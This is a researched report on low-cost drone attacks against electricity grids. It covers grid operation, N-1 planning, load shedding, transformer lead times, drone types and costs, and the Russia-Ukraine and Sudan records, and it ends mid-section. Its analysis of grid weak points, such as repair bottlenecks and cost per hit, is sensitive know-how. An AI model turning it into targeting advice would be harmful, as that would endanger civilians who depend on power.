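# Low-cost drones, artificial intelligence and attacks on civilian electricity grids

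## How electricity grids work and what low-cost drones are

Low-cost drones are uncrewed aircraft cheap enough to lose on every flight. Most of those that threaten power supplies are one-way attack drones, which carry an explosive and explode on impact. Russia has used them against Ukraine's energy grid and other targets since 2022, and by late 2025 it was launching thousands a month. Governments elsewhere now ask whether a small group could do similar harm in a country at peace, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would make that easier. The answers depend on how grids fail and recover, and on what different types of drone can do.

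Energy planners already take the drone threat seriously. In Axios' *Drones have created a new energy security landscape*, Gregory Brew of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argued that anyone building energy infrastructure where armed conflict is even remotely possible will have to consider drone defence. Tatiana Mitrova of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy explained that the industry spent a century building large, concentrated sites for economies of scale, and now "the bigger the target, the bigger the damage."

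### From the power plant to the socket

Power plants generate electricity, and transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, which reduces losses. The lines run to substations, which switch electricity and use transformers to change its voltage. Shorter, lower-voltage distribution lines then carry the power to homes and businesses. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*, the American system has thousands of miles of transmission lines and millions of miles of distribution lines.

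Unlike a water or gas network, an electricity grid stores very little. The EPA notes that plants mostly have to generate electricity at the time people use it. Because use changes with the hour and the weather, operators watch the system in real time and adjust it constantly, which the US Department of Energy's *Electricity* treats as basic to reliable service. An imbalance of even a few percent can lead to a system emergency, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Clarification on the Reasons for Power Outages and the Distribution of Electricity* (2025).

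To close a gap before anyone loses power, operators can raise output at plants that are running below capacity or standing by, import from neighbours, or call on customers who have agreed in advance to use less. All of these depend on the wires as well as the plants, so cities can lose power even when a country has enough generation in total. The Ukrainian ministry describes regions with a surplus that engineers cannot move to the regions that need it, because the lines and substations in between lack the capacity or are damaged.

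### The N-1 standard

Equipment also fails in peacetime, so planners usually follow the N-1 standard, under which a grid must keep working after losing any one component. According to Netzentwicklungsplan, the planning site of Germany's transmission operators, this means that if one transformer or circuit fails when the grid is at its maximum forecast load, the failure must not spread or interrupt supply unduly. Voltage must also stay within limits, and the remaining equipment must not overload. The rule is looser for local distribution grids, where planners accept some interruptions if crews can end them within a set time. It is stricter for a few sensitive places, such as those supplying chemical or steel works, where planners allow for one component failing while another is out of service.

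European law makes transmission operators responsible for meeting the N-1 standard. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires them to list possible failures and simulate each one to check that the equipment still in service could cope. It uses a separate term, "exceptional contingency", for simultaneous failures with a common cause, and a large air raid fits that definition. So a grid can fully meet the N-1 standard without any assurance that it would withstand an attack on several points in one night.

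SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, points out that the N-1 rule also does not account for how likely a given failure is or how large an area would lose power.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland electricity supply in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, with no attacker involved. *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish system operator Red Eléctrica, attributes the blackout to a series of cumulative circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and caused generators to disconnect one after another. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this explanation because it puts much of the fault on the power plants. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reached a broader conclusion, which the trade publication Digital Substation summarises as a systemic failure of voltage management.

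### Load shedding

When supply still falls short, operators deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the system running, which is called load shedding. *Why are electricity outage schedules introduced*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, explains that automatic protection would otherwise start uncontrolled shutdowns, causing a larger blackout that would take much longer to reverse.

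Suppose a country needs 10 gigawatts (GW) at all times but can supply only 8. The shortfall is 2 GW, or 20% of demand. If operators rotate the cuts evenly, each customer goes without power for 20% of the day, or 4.8 hours.

In practice, ordinary households lose power for longer, because some users are exempt from the cuts. Ukraine exempts hospitals, water utilities, heat suppliers and defence plants, among others. If exempt users take 2 of the 10 GW in the example, the whole shortfall falls on the other 8 GW, and everyone else loses power for a quarter of the day, or six hours. Demand also varies during the day, so a grid may be short of power in the evening but have enough at three in the morning.

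*What are outage groups*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, describes how the country rotates power cuts. Operators first restrict industrial and other large consumers. If that is not enough, they impose hourly cuts on households and other non-exempt customers, who are divided into six equal groups, each split in half. Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, decides how many groups must be off in each region and hour, and the regional distribution companies draw up the timetable. In the ministry's example, shedding a quarter of non-exempt demand would mean that three of the twelve half-groups were off at any time. A single cut may last five to seven hours, and at least two hours of supply must follow. Emergency cuts have no timetable. Distribution companies carry them out within 15 minutes of an order, and customers hear about them afterwards.

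Published outage hours are a rough measure of the damage from an attack, because they also depend on the weather, electricity imports, exemptions from power cuts and the condition of the lines.

### Why repair time matters as much as damage

In the same invented country, an attack has left supply 2 GW short. Under the simple rotation, each customer loses 9.6 hours of power in total if crews restore the missing supply in two days, and 480 hours if the same physical damage takes 100 days to repair.

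When attacks are repeated, repair time determines how large the shortage is as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a country starts with 10 GW of capacity and attacks knock out 0.5 GW every week. If each repair takes four weeks, about 2 GW will be out of action at any time, because four weeks' worth of damage is always unrepaired. If each repair takes two weeks, the loss falls to about 1 GW. In this simple model, halving repair time reduces the loss as much as preventing half of the damage.

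How long a repair takes depends on what broke. The Iberian blackout was total, yet according to Digital Substation, supply was back within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Plants had disconnected, and operators had to bring them back in order, but they did not have to wait for replacements to be built. New heavy equipment takes much longer to get. In an industry survey for the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), buyers faced waits of up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables. The IEA found that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. For the United States, Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports a steeper rise, from about six months to more than two years within four years. The two accounts probably cover different mixes of equipment, but both describe a market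 with little spare capacity.

Tuddenham also covers a Johns Hopkins University study of future transformer supply. If demand for electricity stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, and about 25% short if trade disruption cuts off materials. If demand grows modestly, there will be enough transformers. Data centres account for much of the pressure on supply, and utilities will have to bid against them for transformers.

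These waits are an upper bound on how long customers go without power, because crews can patch damaged equipment, fit a spare, or supply an area through backup lines from other transformers. The Ukrainian ministry notes that crews must cut power to some consumers before connecting those lines. Manufacturers usually build transformers to order, which limits how often one can replace another.

### Types of drone

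The long-range weapon in most reports of attacks on power supplies is the Shahed-type drone, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the larger and more common model a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres, depending on the estimate. Russia received its first shipment from Iran in August 2022 and has since set up its own production lines.

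Nobody outside the factories knows the drone's price, and the evidence supports little more precision than "tens of thousands of dollars." The CSIS profile gives $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* cites an early estimate of about $80,000, which a British analyst based on the parts of a captured drone, and uses a deliberately high figure of $35,000 for later, simplified production. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the price at about $70,000, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Even the highest estimate is cheap for a weapon that flies so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* describes the drone's price as a fraction of the cost of a cruise or ballistic missile.

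First-person-view (FPV) drones are much smaller. The operator steers using live video from the drone's camera, and armies use them mostly near the front line, against vehicles and soldiers. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), puts their range at a few dozen kilometres. Those that trail a fibre-optic cable typically reach 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). A basic radio-controlled model can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), so the price of one Shahed-type drone would buy about a hundred. A newer class, between FPV and Shahed-type drones, has a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and costs thousands of dollars. Ukraine uses these drones against Russian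 supply convoys.

Long-range drones have so far come from states and from forces that states supply, such as the Houthis in Yemen, while small camera drones are consumer goods in most countries. Evidence about what long-range drones do to a grid in wartime does not directly apply to small groups using camera drones.

Decoy drones carry no warhead. They are meant to overload air defences, according to Re: Russia (2025), a Russian-affairs analysis site, and in mid-2025 they made up around half of the drones in Russia's attacks. They are cheaper than the armed drones they accompany, though few reliable prices are public. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 "Shahed-type" launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. The other 40% were decoys, so the total overstates the number of armed drones launched.

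Cheap, expendable drones also include uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, some of which are used much like torpedoes. Most of the evidence on electricity grids concerns aerial drones. Aerial drones include the interceptors that Ukraine now builds to bring down other drones.

### Three meanings of "AI drone"

Journalists and officials use the phrase "AI drone" for at least three things, and the evidence for each is separate.

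Some drones fly a pre-set route. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* explains that the earliest Gerans followed a path their crews had programmed before launch and could not send any information back. This is an old kind of automation and needs no AI in the current sense. Many later Gerans carry a radio link that lets an operator on the ground watch live video and redirect the drone, so a human makes the judgements.

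Onboard autonomy means that software on the drone does work an operator would otherwise do, such as navigating or following a target. The RSIS commentary describes Ukraine's intermediate-range drones as "semi-autonomous" because AI guidance helps them home in on a target. The term can mean anything from holding a course after a person has picked the target to choosing the target, and it is often unclear from reports which of these the drone did.

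The phrase can also refer to general AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, when they help people with technical work. The model doesn't have to be aboard the drone. The important factor for policy is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources alone, such as a search engine or a textbook. Whether a drone has AI aboard, or how advanced its guidance is, doesn't show whether a chatbot helped its builders.

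### The evidence and its weak points

War records are the largest body of evidence, with dates and counts for thousands of launches. Most of the counts come from the warring parties. Ukraine's Air Force, for example, was assessing its own performance when it reported an interception rate (the share of launched drones it shot down or diverted) of 94% for the raid of 13 and 14 May 2026. The records also describe attacks by a state with factories, so they are a poor guide to what a few people could do.

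Evidence from countries at peace comes from incident reports, court cases and exercises. This evidence is limited because attacks are few, many drone sightings never get a firm explanation, and the organisers of an exercise choose its assumptions. Reports on drones now in use are the main source on onboard AI, and much of their content comes from manufacturers and armed forces with a product or a success to advertise.

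Experiments with AI models can compare people who have a model with people who do not, which is impossible with war records. But researchers test safe stand-ins for the real tasks, often using models that newer ones soon replace. Results from protecting grids come from real conditions but lack a control group, so a site may have survived because of its defences or because the enemy aimed elsewhere. Legal documents set out exactly what states have forbidden or promised, but not whether they comply.

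## The record from the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power supply every winter since 2022, and no other conflict has produced as much data about drones and electricity grids. The data are hard to interpret because most large attacks combined drones with missiles and most counts come from Ukrainian officials. Ukraine has also attacked the grid in Russian-occupied Crimea, where drones seem to have done most of the damage.

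### Four winters and the start of a fifth

Russia launched fewer than ten Shahed-type drones in September 2022, the first month it used them. In October it launched about 250, out of roughly 510 missiles and drones of all types, according to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026). President Vladimir Putin described the first mass strikes, on 10 October, as a response to the explosion that had damaged Russia's bridge to Crimea two days earlier. Within weeks, Ukraine was imposing rotating power cuts across most of the country.

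Those first attacks mainly damaged the transmission network. In spring 2024 Ukraine also lost power plants, with more than 9 GW of generating capacity destroyed, according to its officials. Marcus Welsch, a German analyst, publishes a monthly bulletin from his database of the air war. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) calls March 2024 the most critical month so far for Ukraine's air defences. More cruise and ballistic missiles got through that month than in any other, and drones were still a small part of the campaign.

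By the second half of 2025, Russia was launching 5,000 to 6,000 Shahed-type drones a month. In October 2025 it used slightly fewer drones than in September but more than three times as many ballistic missiles, and Welsch judged the destruction the most extensive of that year so far. CSIS reports that missiles and nearly 500 drones left over a million people without power on the night of 13 December. Ukraine was also stopping a smaller share of missiles. Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026), using figures compiled by the Kyiv investment company Dragon Capital, shows that the air force reported downing 26 of 73 missiles (36%) in the first two weeks of January 2026, compared with a monthly average of 60% since October 2022. That winter, households in several regions had no electricity at all, and sometimes industry had none either.

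CSIS found that Russia attacks harder in winter. After controlling for other seasonal effects, monthly damage in an average region rises by nearly 20%. Launches of Shahed-type drones rise by about 24%, cruise missiles by 14% and ballistic missiles by 8%. These increases are small compared with the growth from year to year.

The mix of weapons changed again in 2026. Russia launched a record 7,503 long-range drones in May but only 4,861 in July, according to Welsch in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*. Its missile launches rose to 376 in July, the highest monthly total of the war. Welsch thinks drone launches fell mainly because Russian factories were switching to faster, jet-powered models. Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia was also holding back about 6,200 drones for the winter, but an analysis of serial numbers on drones launched up to mid-2026 found little sign of a stockpile.

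The attacks on energy intensified again after the summer. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament on 30 October that Russia had carried out more than 350 attacks on energy infrastructure since September and damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). The equipment total covers substations and power plants, and does not separate minor damage, such as a scorched casing, from the destruction of a transformer.

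The largest attack on the energy system that year came four days later. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) reports the minister's count of 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles. The attack reached ten regions and halted three thermal power plants belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company.

Attacks have since become more frequent. The minister's figures for September and October average about six a day. Officials counted 79 in the last full week of November, or about eleven a day, according to the Associated Press report *Russian air attacks hit Ukrainian energy sites in 6 regions* (ABC News, 2026), though that count includes oil and gas sites. Shmyhal counted more than 40 attacks on the energy sector in the first three days of December, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія завдала понад 40 ударів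 по енергетиці за перші три дні зими* (2026).

The number of reconnections also rose. Crews restored power to nearly 5 million consumers in July, according to the Ukrainian Energy Ministry's *Ukrainian power engineers restored electricity supply to nearly 5 million consumers* (2026), and to almost 15 million in November, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026). These totals presumably count reconnections rather than people, so a household that lost power in three separate attacks would be counted three times.

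*Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the grid operator then extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for 4 December. Under Ukraine's rotation system, this probably means that cuts could happen at any hour, not that most of the country had no power all day. Shmyhal also accused Russia of striking repair crews, which would both deepen and prolong the shortage.

Welsch puts Ukraine's generating capacity in summer 2026 at about 12 GW, down from 32 GW after the 2022 invasion and 54.5 GW before 2014. The fall reflects both bombing and Russia's occupation of territory with power stations, including the 6 GW Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which it seized in March 2022. The published percentages are only rough guides. In late 2025 Welsch wrote that Ukraine had lost 70% of its generation since 2022, but a fall from 32 to 12 GW is 63%, so the two figures cannot share a baseline.

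### The blackouts in Crimea

Ukraine began a concentrated campaign against Crimea's electricity in the summer of 2026. On 23 June, after a large drone attack, a spokesman for the Russian-installed authorities said that about half of the peninsula had no power (Kyiv Independent, *Half of Crimea without electricity after Ukrainian strikes, Russian proxy claims*). On 1 July Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, its military's drone branch, started an operation called "Crimean Switch Off" (hromadske, 2026). By 27 July the forces' commander, Robert Brovdi, had claimed hits on 154 energy facilities in Crimea and other occupied territory (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine reports hitting 14 energy facilities in occupied Crimea over 3 days*).

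Russian-appointed officials confirmed the outages, but not that number. Chapple reports in *Crimea Goes Dark As Ukrainian Drones Target Electrical Grid* that Krymenergo, the local electricity supplier, listed 19 towns and settlements still without power on 7 July and blamed "enemy drone strikes". Later that month, the company said it could not supply some settlements at all. Sergey Aksyonov, the Russian-installed head of Crimea, said precise outage schedules had become impossible. The cuts disrupted trams and the water supply, and the authorities suspended some commuter trains.

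Ukrainian military intelligence gave the highest estimate, saying that about 1.4 million customers were without electricity at the same time during one week in July, according to LB.ua's *DIU* (2026). Crimea has a little over two million inhabitants, so if "customers" means metered connections, the claim implies an outage across nearly the whole peninsula, much more than Krymenergo admitted.

Ukraine presents the campaign as military. Its navy has described a multi-year effort to sever Crimea's logistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Fires hit Crimea power substations again overnight*. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) describes the aim as isolating a peninsula where Russia concentrates air defences, supply lines and its Black Sea Fleet. The occupation authorities first blamed outages on "technical disruptions" and only later on drones.

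Russia's Ministry of Defence has usually said that it strikes energy sites that serve Ukraine's arms industry, often in retaliation for Ukrainian attacks. In August 2026, however, it announced further attacks with the words "In winter you will freeze", according to *UN panel*, a CNN report carried by KSL.

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a United Nations body, did not accept the military explanation. It concluded in October 2026 that Russia was following a state policy of depriving civilians of essential services and causing suffering, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). The commission also looked at Ukraine's strikes on energy sites in Russia and the occupied territories, but Russia refused it access and did not answer its questions. The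 commission therefore made no comparable finding about Crimea, for or against Ukraine.

### How analysts count the damage

Most figures on the air war are based on the Ukrainian Air Force's reports of how many weapons it detected and how many it stopped. CSIS and Welsch both use these reports but measure different things.

CSIS collects the air force's reports of damage in each region and checks them against open sources such as photographs and local news. It found 358 such reports in 2023, 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025. Its main measure is the "damage-day", a day on which a region had at least one report of damage. The median front-line region had 2 damage-days a month in 2023 and 12 in 2025. In regions far from the front and the coast, the median rose only from 2 to 3.

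Damage-days do not measure how severe the damage was. A region that loses a power station in one night scores one, while a region where falling debris starts a small fire on five different days scores five. A region also cannot score more than 31 in a month. Welsch counted hits in and around Kharkiv on 28 of the 30 days of June 2026, so the attacks there could have become twice as heavy without changing the score much. The reports cover all kinds of damage, including damage to houses, ports and railways, so the loss of electricity cannot be worked out from them.

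The damage reports counted by CSIS also grew much more slowly than the number of drones. Russia launched about 55,000 drones in 2025, nearly four times the roughly 14,700 that an earlier CSIS study counted from September 2022 to the end of 2024. Damage reports in 2025 were about one and a half times the total for the two years before. Better defences or a growing share of decoy drones could explain the difference. The counting method could also explain it, if one report covers many hits in the same region.

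Welsch counts launches and adds information from civil and military administrations about the places hit. He describes his monthly missile totals as approximate, because Ukraine's reporting has irregularities, and estimates that they differ from other open sources by less than 10%. Over more than two years, his totals differed from those of CSIS by 1.6%. Both databases depend on the air force's reports, so the close match suggests that the figures were copied and added up correctly, but it is little evidence that the reports were accurate.

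Launch totals are also incomplete. Welsch's monthly figures cover long-range attacks on cities and infrastructure but leave out most attacks near the front line, where glide bombs, artillery and small drones also cut power. When the count of long-range drones fell in June 2026, Ukraine's Air Force suspected that Russia was sending more of them to the front, so total launches may have fallen by less than the count did.

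Ukraine also withholds information on purpose. Welsch avoids detailed accounts of damage because they would help Russia judge its attacks. ABC News reports that on 28 November 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky approved measures that ban media coverage of repairs, protective construction and the aftermath of strikes on critical infrastructure. Outside researchers will have less information to check official totals this winter than in any previous winter.

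### Where interception rates disagree

Published interception rates for drones are fairly consistent. Ukraine's air force reported stopping 4,242 of 5,312 drones in October 2025, or just under 80%, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso (2025). Welsch gives the same rate. The rate had recovered to 90.1% by June 2026 but fell to 86.8% in July, mainly because of the jet-powered models.

Published interception rates for ballistic missiles conflict. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, which appeared around July, gives a rate of 10.2% for the 167 missiles launched since January 2026. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* gives 37% for the first quarter of the year and 17% for April, and later issues give 26% for May and 41% for June. All of these rates are above 10.2%, so no average of them could produce the CSIS figure. Welsch's average of 78 launches a month also implies about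 470 missiles in the first half of the year, almost three times the CSIS count.

Differences in classification probably explain part of the gap. For October 2025, CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* lists 74 cruise and 148 ballistic missiles, while Welsch lists 162 and 108. Welsch's total of 270 matches the air force total reported by Espreso, and the CSIS total is 48 lower. The choice of period also matters because interception rates can change within months. Over three large attacks on Kyiv in June and July 2026, the ballistic interception rate fell from 44% to 17% and then to zero. *Financial Times* figures cited by Re: Russia (2025) show a similar fall the year before, from 37% in August to 6% in October.

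CSIS also wrongly describes the 2026 rate as "a drop of over 200 percent" since the start of the war, but no rate can fall by more than 100%. The rate has clearly fallen, since Ukraine is short of the interceptors that can stop ballistic missiles, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

A weapon that gets past the defences also does not necessarily hit anything. In June 2026, 571 drones evaded interception, and Welsch counted 485 objects struck. In the July issue he attributes "160 additional drone hits" to the lower interception rate. That number is 3.3% of the 4,861 drones launched, so it represents additional drones that got through rather than additional hits. He also reports in the same issue that drone hits kept falling.

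### What a hit costs

CSIS published the best-known estimate of what Russia's drones cost per hit. It assumed a price of $35,000 per drone and found that about 90% failed to reach their targets between September 2022 and December 2024. Russia therefore had to launch ten drones on average, costing $350,000, for each hit. The cheapest missile by this measure, the Kh-22 cruise missile, cost around $1 million per hit.

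For autumn 2025, CSIS estimated a higher hit rate of 15 to 20%, which lowers the cost per hit to between $175,000 and $233,000. But the 20% figure is almost exactly the share of drones that the air force failed to stop that October, so it looks like an upper limit on the hit rate rather than a count of targets struck. For 2026, Welsch's count of objects struck, divided by the number of drones launched, gives much lower hit rates and a higher cost per hit.

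| Period and source | Hit rate | Cost per hit at $35,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to December 2024, CSIS | 10% | $350,000 |
| Autumn 2025, CSIS, lower estimate | 15% | $233,000 |
| Autumn 2025, CSIS, upper estimate | 20% | $175,000 |
| May 2026, from Welsch's counts | 6.1% | $573,000 |
| June 2026, from Welsch's counts | 8.4% | $415,000 |

The price per drone is as uncertain as the hit rate. Published estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000, so at a 10% hit rate each hit would cost between $200,000 and $800,000. The cost per hit would be lower if some of the drones were cheap decoys, which CSIS could not separate from armed drones. For example, if 40 of every 100 drones were decoys that cost nothing, and the other 60 cost $35,000 each, ten hits would cost $210,000 each.

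The calculation's biggest omission is the effect of each hit. It counts a drone that burns out a warehouse the same as one that disables a substation, and it includes neither the price of the damage nor the hours of lost power. It also leaves out Ukraine's costs and Russia's spending on factories, launch crews and intelligence. Russia's spending matters a good deal when people use the figure to argue that anyone could afford such a campaign. On the Ukrainian side, CSIS notes that a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and the missile for the NASAMS air defence system slightly over $1 million, though Ukraine stops many drones with machine guns and jamming, which cost far less.

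Drones also look less cheap per pound of explosive delivered. A Shahed-type drone carries about 110 pounds and a Kh-22 missile about 2,200. At the CSIS cost per hit, Russia pays roughly $3,200 per pound delivered by drone and about $450 per pound delivered by Kh-22.

### Drones compared with missiles

It is hard to say which weapon did the harm in the attack of 3 November 2026. Russia used 289 drones and 76 missiles, three power plants stopped generating, and DTEK attributed the result to both weapons together. CSIS puts a drone's warhead at about 50 kilograms and says that Russia's standard missiles carry up to ten times as much. Missiles made up about a fifth of the weapons launched that day, but if each carried the maximum, they would have accounted for over 70% of the explosives. That share could be lower if the average missile carried less, or higher if many of the drones were decoys.

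Welsch has made a similar estimate for whole months, counting only weapons that got through. Drones accounted for around 40% of the explosive charge in 2025 and 28% in July 2026. The July total was about 87,000 kilograms. That works out at an average of 5 kilograms for each drone launched and about 167 for each missile launched, over thirty times as much.

Welsch calculates these totals by multiplying the number of weapons that got through by the size of their warheads, so heavy weapons inevitably account for most of the total. The method cannot show whether a tonne of explosive from missiles does more harm to a power supply than a tonne from drones. The history of the campaign is better evidence, and it also mostly points to missiles. Ukraine lost the 9 GW in spring 2024, when Russia used few drones and Ukraine intercepted a low share of missiles. The destruction in October 2025 was the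 worst of the year to that point, and Russia used fewer drones and many more missiles that month.

Drones have a larger effect than the amount of explosive they carry would suggest. Large missile attacks come a few times a month, while drones arrive almost every night. CSIS finds that repeated drone strikes on the same substations slow repairs and use up spare parts. Drones also occupy air defences during mixed attacks, so they are indirectly responsible for some of the damage missiles cause. No published figure separates the effects of drones and missiles, and separating them may not be possible.

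Crimea is the closest case to a test of drones on their own. Blackouts covered much of the peninsula for weeks in July 2026, and both the Ukrainian military and Krymenergo attribute them to drones. So drones can cut power across a region without a large missile campaign. But an army launched these drones from nearby, and the grid was small. Before 2014, Crimea drew over 80% of its electricity from mainland Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moscow will fall* (2026). Ukraine had also spent years weakening the Russian air defences there and was attacking the peninsula's fuel supplies at the same time.

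Missiles probably did most of the damage to Ukraine's large power plants, while drones let Russia keep damaging the rest of the grid at a price it could sustain. The same level of drone attacks without missiles would still have caused serious shortages, but there is little reason to think it would have knocked out as much generating capacity.

### Effects on heat, water, health and displacement

Much of the harm to civilians comes from disruption to other services that need electricity. After the 2024 attacks, UN human rights monitors found that the destruction had compromised water distribution, sewage, heating and hot water, according to DTEK's *UN human rights report says Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system breached*. Heating is the most urgent of these. Many Ukrainian cities heat apartment blocks from central plants, so one damaged plant or failed pump can leave thousands of homes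 cold.

The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far. Temperatures fell to −21°C, and millions of people had long outages of heating, electricity, water and gas. The UN commission took accounts from 255 people in nine regions. A 53-year-old man in Kyiv said he had tried to stay awake all night for fear of dying of cold in his sleep. Older people and people who could not manage stairs often stayed in unheated flats during air raids, because a power cut could trap them in a lift. Some had no working medical devices. Schools closed for long periods, and parents said their children fell ill in cold homes.

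According to CNN's account of the commission's report, Ukraine's medical authorities recorded deaths from low temperatures in homes and hospitals, and hospital staff treated patients who had developed frostbite and hypothermia indoors. The account gives no total for the deaths or the injuries. The commission's interviews show how long outages harm people, but it did not choose interviewees at random, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of harm was. Deaths from cold are also easy to undercount, since many would be recorded as heart or lung disease.

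Water may become the larger problem. Shmyhal warned in August 2026 that Russia was preparing attacks on water and sewage systems, and said people can hardly last more than three days without them. Sewage pumps and water treatment also stop when the power fails, so residents can lose both services even without a direct attack on them.

Evidence on displacement is thin. Culverwell reports that many residents had begun to leave Kyiv by early November 2026 for fear of another harsh winter. Counting them would reveal little about the effect of attacks on the grid, because they may be escaping the cold, the missiles or both. The air war was deadliest in July 2026, when most of the country did not need heating and at least 377 civilians were killed.

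### Whether the campaign coerces Ukraine

CSIS interprets the attacks as coercion, an attempt to make Ukraine's leaders accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Theorists distinguish punishment, which makes resistance more painful, from denial, which makes it less effective. Attacks on a grid can do both, because the same wires supply homes and arms factories.

The pattern of damage does not show whether Russia is relying on denial or punishment. There have been more damage-days in regions that mattered more to industry before the war, which is consistent with denial, and in regions with more people, which is consistent with punishment. These are largely the same regions, and CSIS acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects. The UN commission's finding of a policy to cause suffering points to punishment, but that finding is about intent and does not show whether the policy works.

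CSIS says the strikes "have not broken Ukrainian political cohesion or forced a rapid settlement." It presents no polling or other measure of cohesion, so this is a judgement based on the fact that Ukraine's government has not collapsed or accepted Russia's main demands. After four winters, that judgement is still reasonable. It also fits the argument of *Bombing to Win* (1996), in which the political scientist Robert Pape argued from twentieth-century air campaigns that punishing civilians rarely wins concessions.

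CSIS nevertheless thinks that the campaign may succeed slowly, through cumulative pressure on air defences, repair crews, public money and patience. Shmyhal estimated in August 2026 that restoring the energy system before winter would cost about €500 million, and repairs at the state gas company another €400 million. He also warned that the attacks could affect the outcome of the war and any peace negotiations. Ukraine's government has an interest in giving such warnings when it asks allies for money and interceptors, but it would also have reasons to play down the danger when it addresses its own public.

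The argument from cumulative pressure is hard to test because it can explain Ukraine holding out, as a sign that the pressure has not yet built up enough, as easily as it can explain a compromise. Stronger evidence would be a concession that Ukraine had previously refused to make, and that power shortages explain better than events at the front or its allies' policies do. Ukraine has not clearly made such a concession. The two governments were preparing to return to peace talks in late October 2026, but power shortages were not the only possible reason. Ukraine was short of interceptors, Russia had been losing oil revenue to Ukrainian strikes, and the United States was pressing Ukraine over fuel prices. Around July, CSIS had predicted that the two long-range campaigns were the most likely way to force a settlement within six months. In early December the attacks were still increasing.

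The stated purpose of Ukraine's campaign in Crimea was denial. Welsch reports that supplies reaching Russian forces through the peninsula fell to a fraction of what they needed, but he attributes this to attacks on bridges, ferries and roads, not to the loss of electricity. The blackouts' effects on trains, trams and water for residents are documented, but how much they hampered the Russian military is unknown.

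## Drone attacks on power supplies in other wars

In 2026, drones also cut electricity in Sudan, Kuwait and Iraqi Kurdistan. The attackers ranged from a state with thousands of drones to a group that nobody has firmly identified, and the expected disruption ranged from hours to months. Most of the evidence comes from news agencies and officials, who rarely counted the people affected, so it is much less detailed than the record from Ukraine.

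### Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The grid was already failing when drone attacks intensified in the autumn of 2026. Fahmy and Abdullah report in *Sudan's power grid nears collapse* (2026) that national output had fallen from 4,400 megawatts (MW) before the war to 1,100 MW before the attacks of late October. That 75% loss built up over three years of ground fighting and drone strikes, so it does not measure the effect of drones alone.

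In October, RSF drones knocked out five power stations in Sudan, according to Al-Monitor's *RSF drones knock out five Sudanese power stations, causing blackouts* (2026). The four affected states have about 14.1 million inhabitants, but probably far fewer people lost power, since some areas would have kept their supply and many homes had no electricity before the attacks.

The best-described blackout began in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, early on 27 October, after a drone hit a major substation. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Large parts of Sudan's capital lose power after drone attack* that large parts of the city had no electricity for more than 12 hours. An official at the state distribution company estimated that the strike could affect 60% of the capital's supply. Hospitals and bakeries had to use generators, and water was short across the city. One diabetic resident went 17 hours without power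 or water and worried about keeping insulin cold.

Over the next five days, drones hit substations in three northern towns and the country's largest thermal power plant, which had a capacity of 500 MW. The attack on the plant destroyed four transformers, damaged three generating units and cut two states off from the national grid. The regional network director expected the effects to last for months. Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, counted 15 substations targeted since early October, but it is unclear how many stopped working.

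In Al-Dabbah, one of the three towns, the strike killed the substation's guard, and the outage closed markets, hospitals and bakeries. A baker there had a generator but could not find diesel. Farmers could not run irrigation pumps at the start of the winter growing season. The Sudan Doctors Network warned that outages endangered dialysis centres, blood banks and the cold storage of vaccines, but it did not say how many patients were harmed. *Drone Attacks Kill Civilians and Cripple Sudan's Power Infrastructure* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that power cuts also disrupted clean water supplies.

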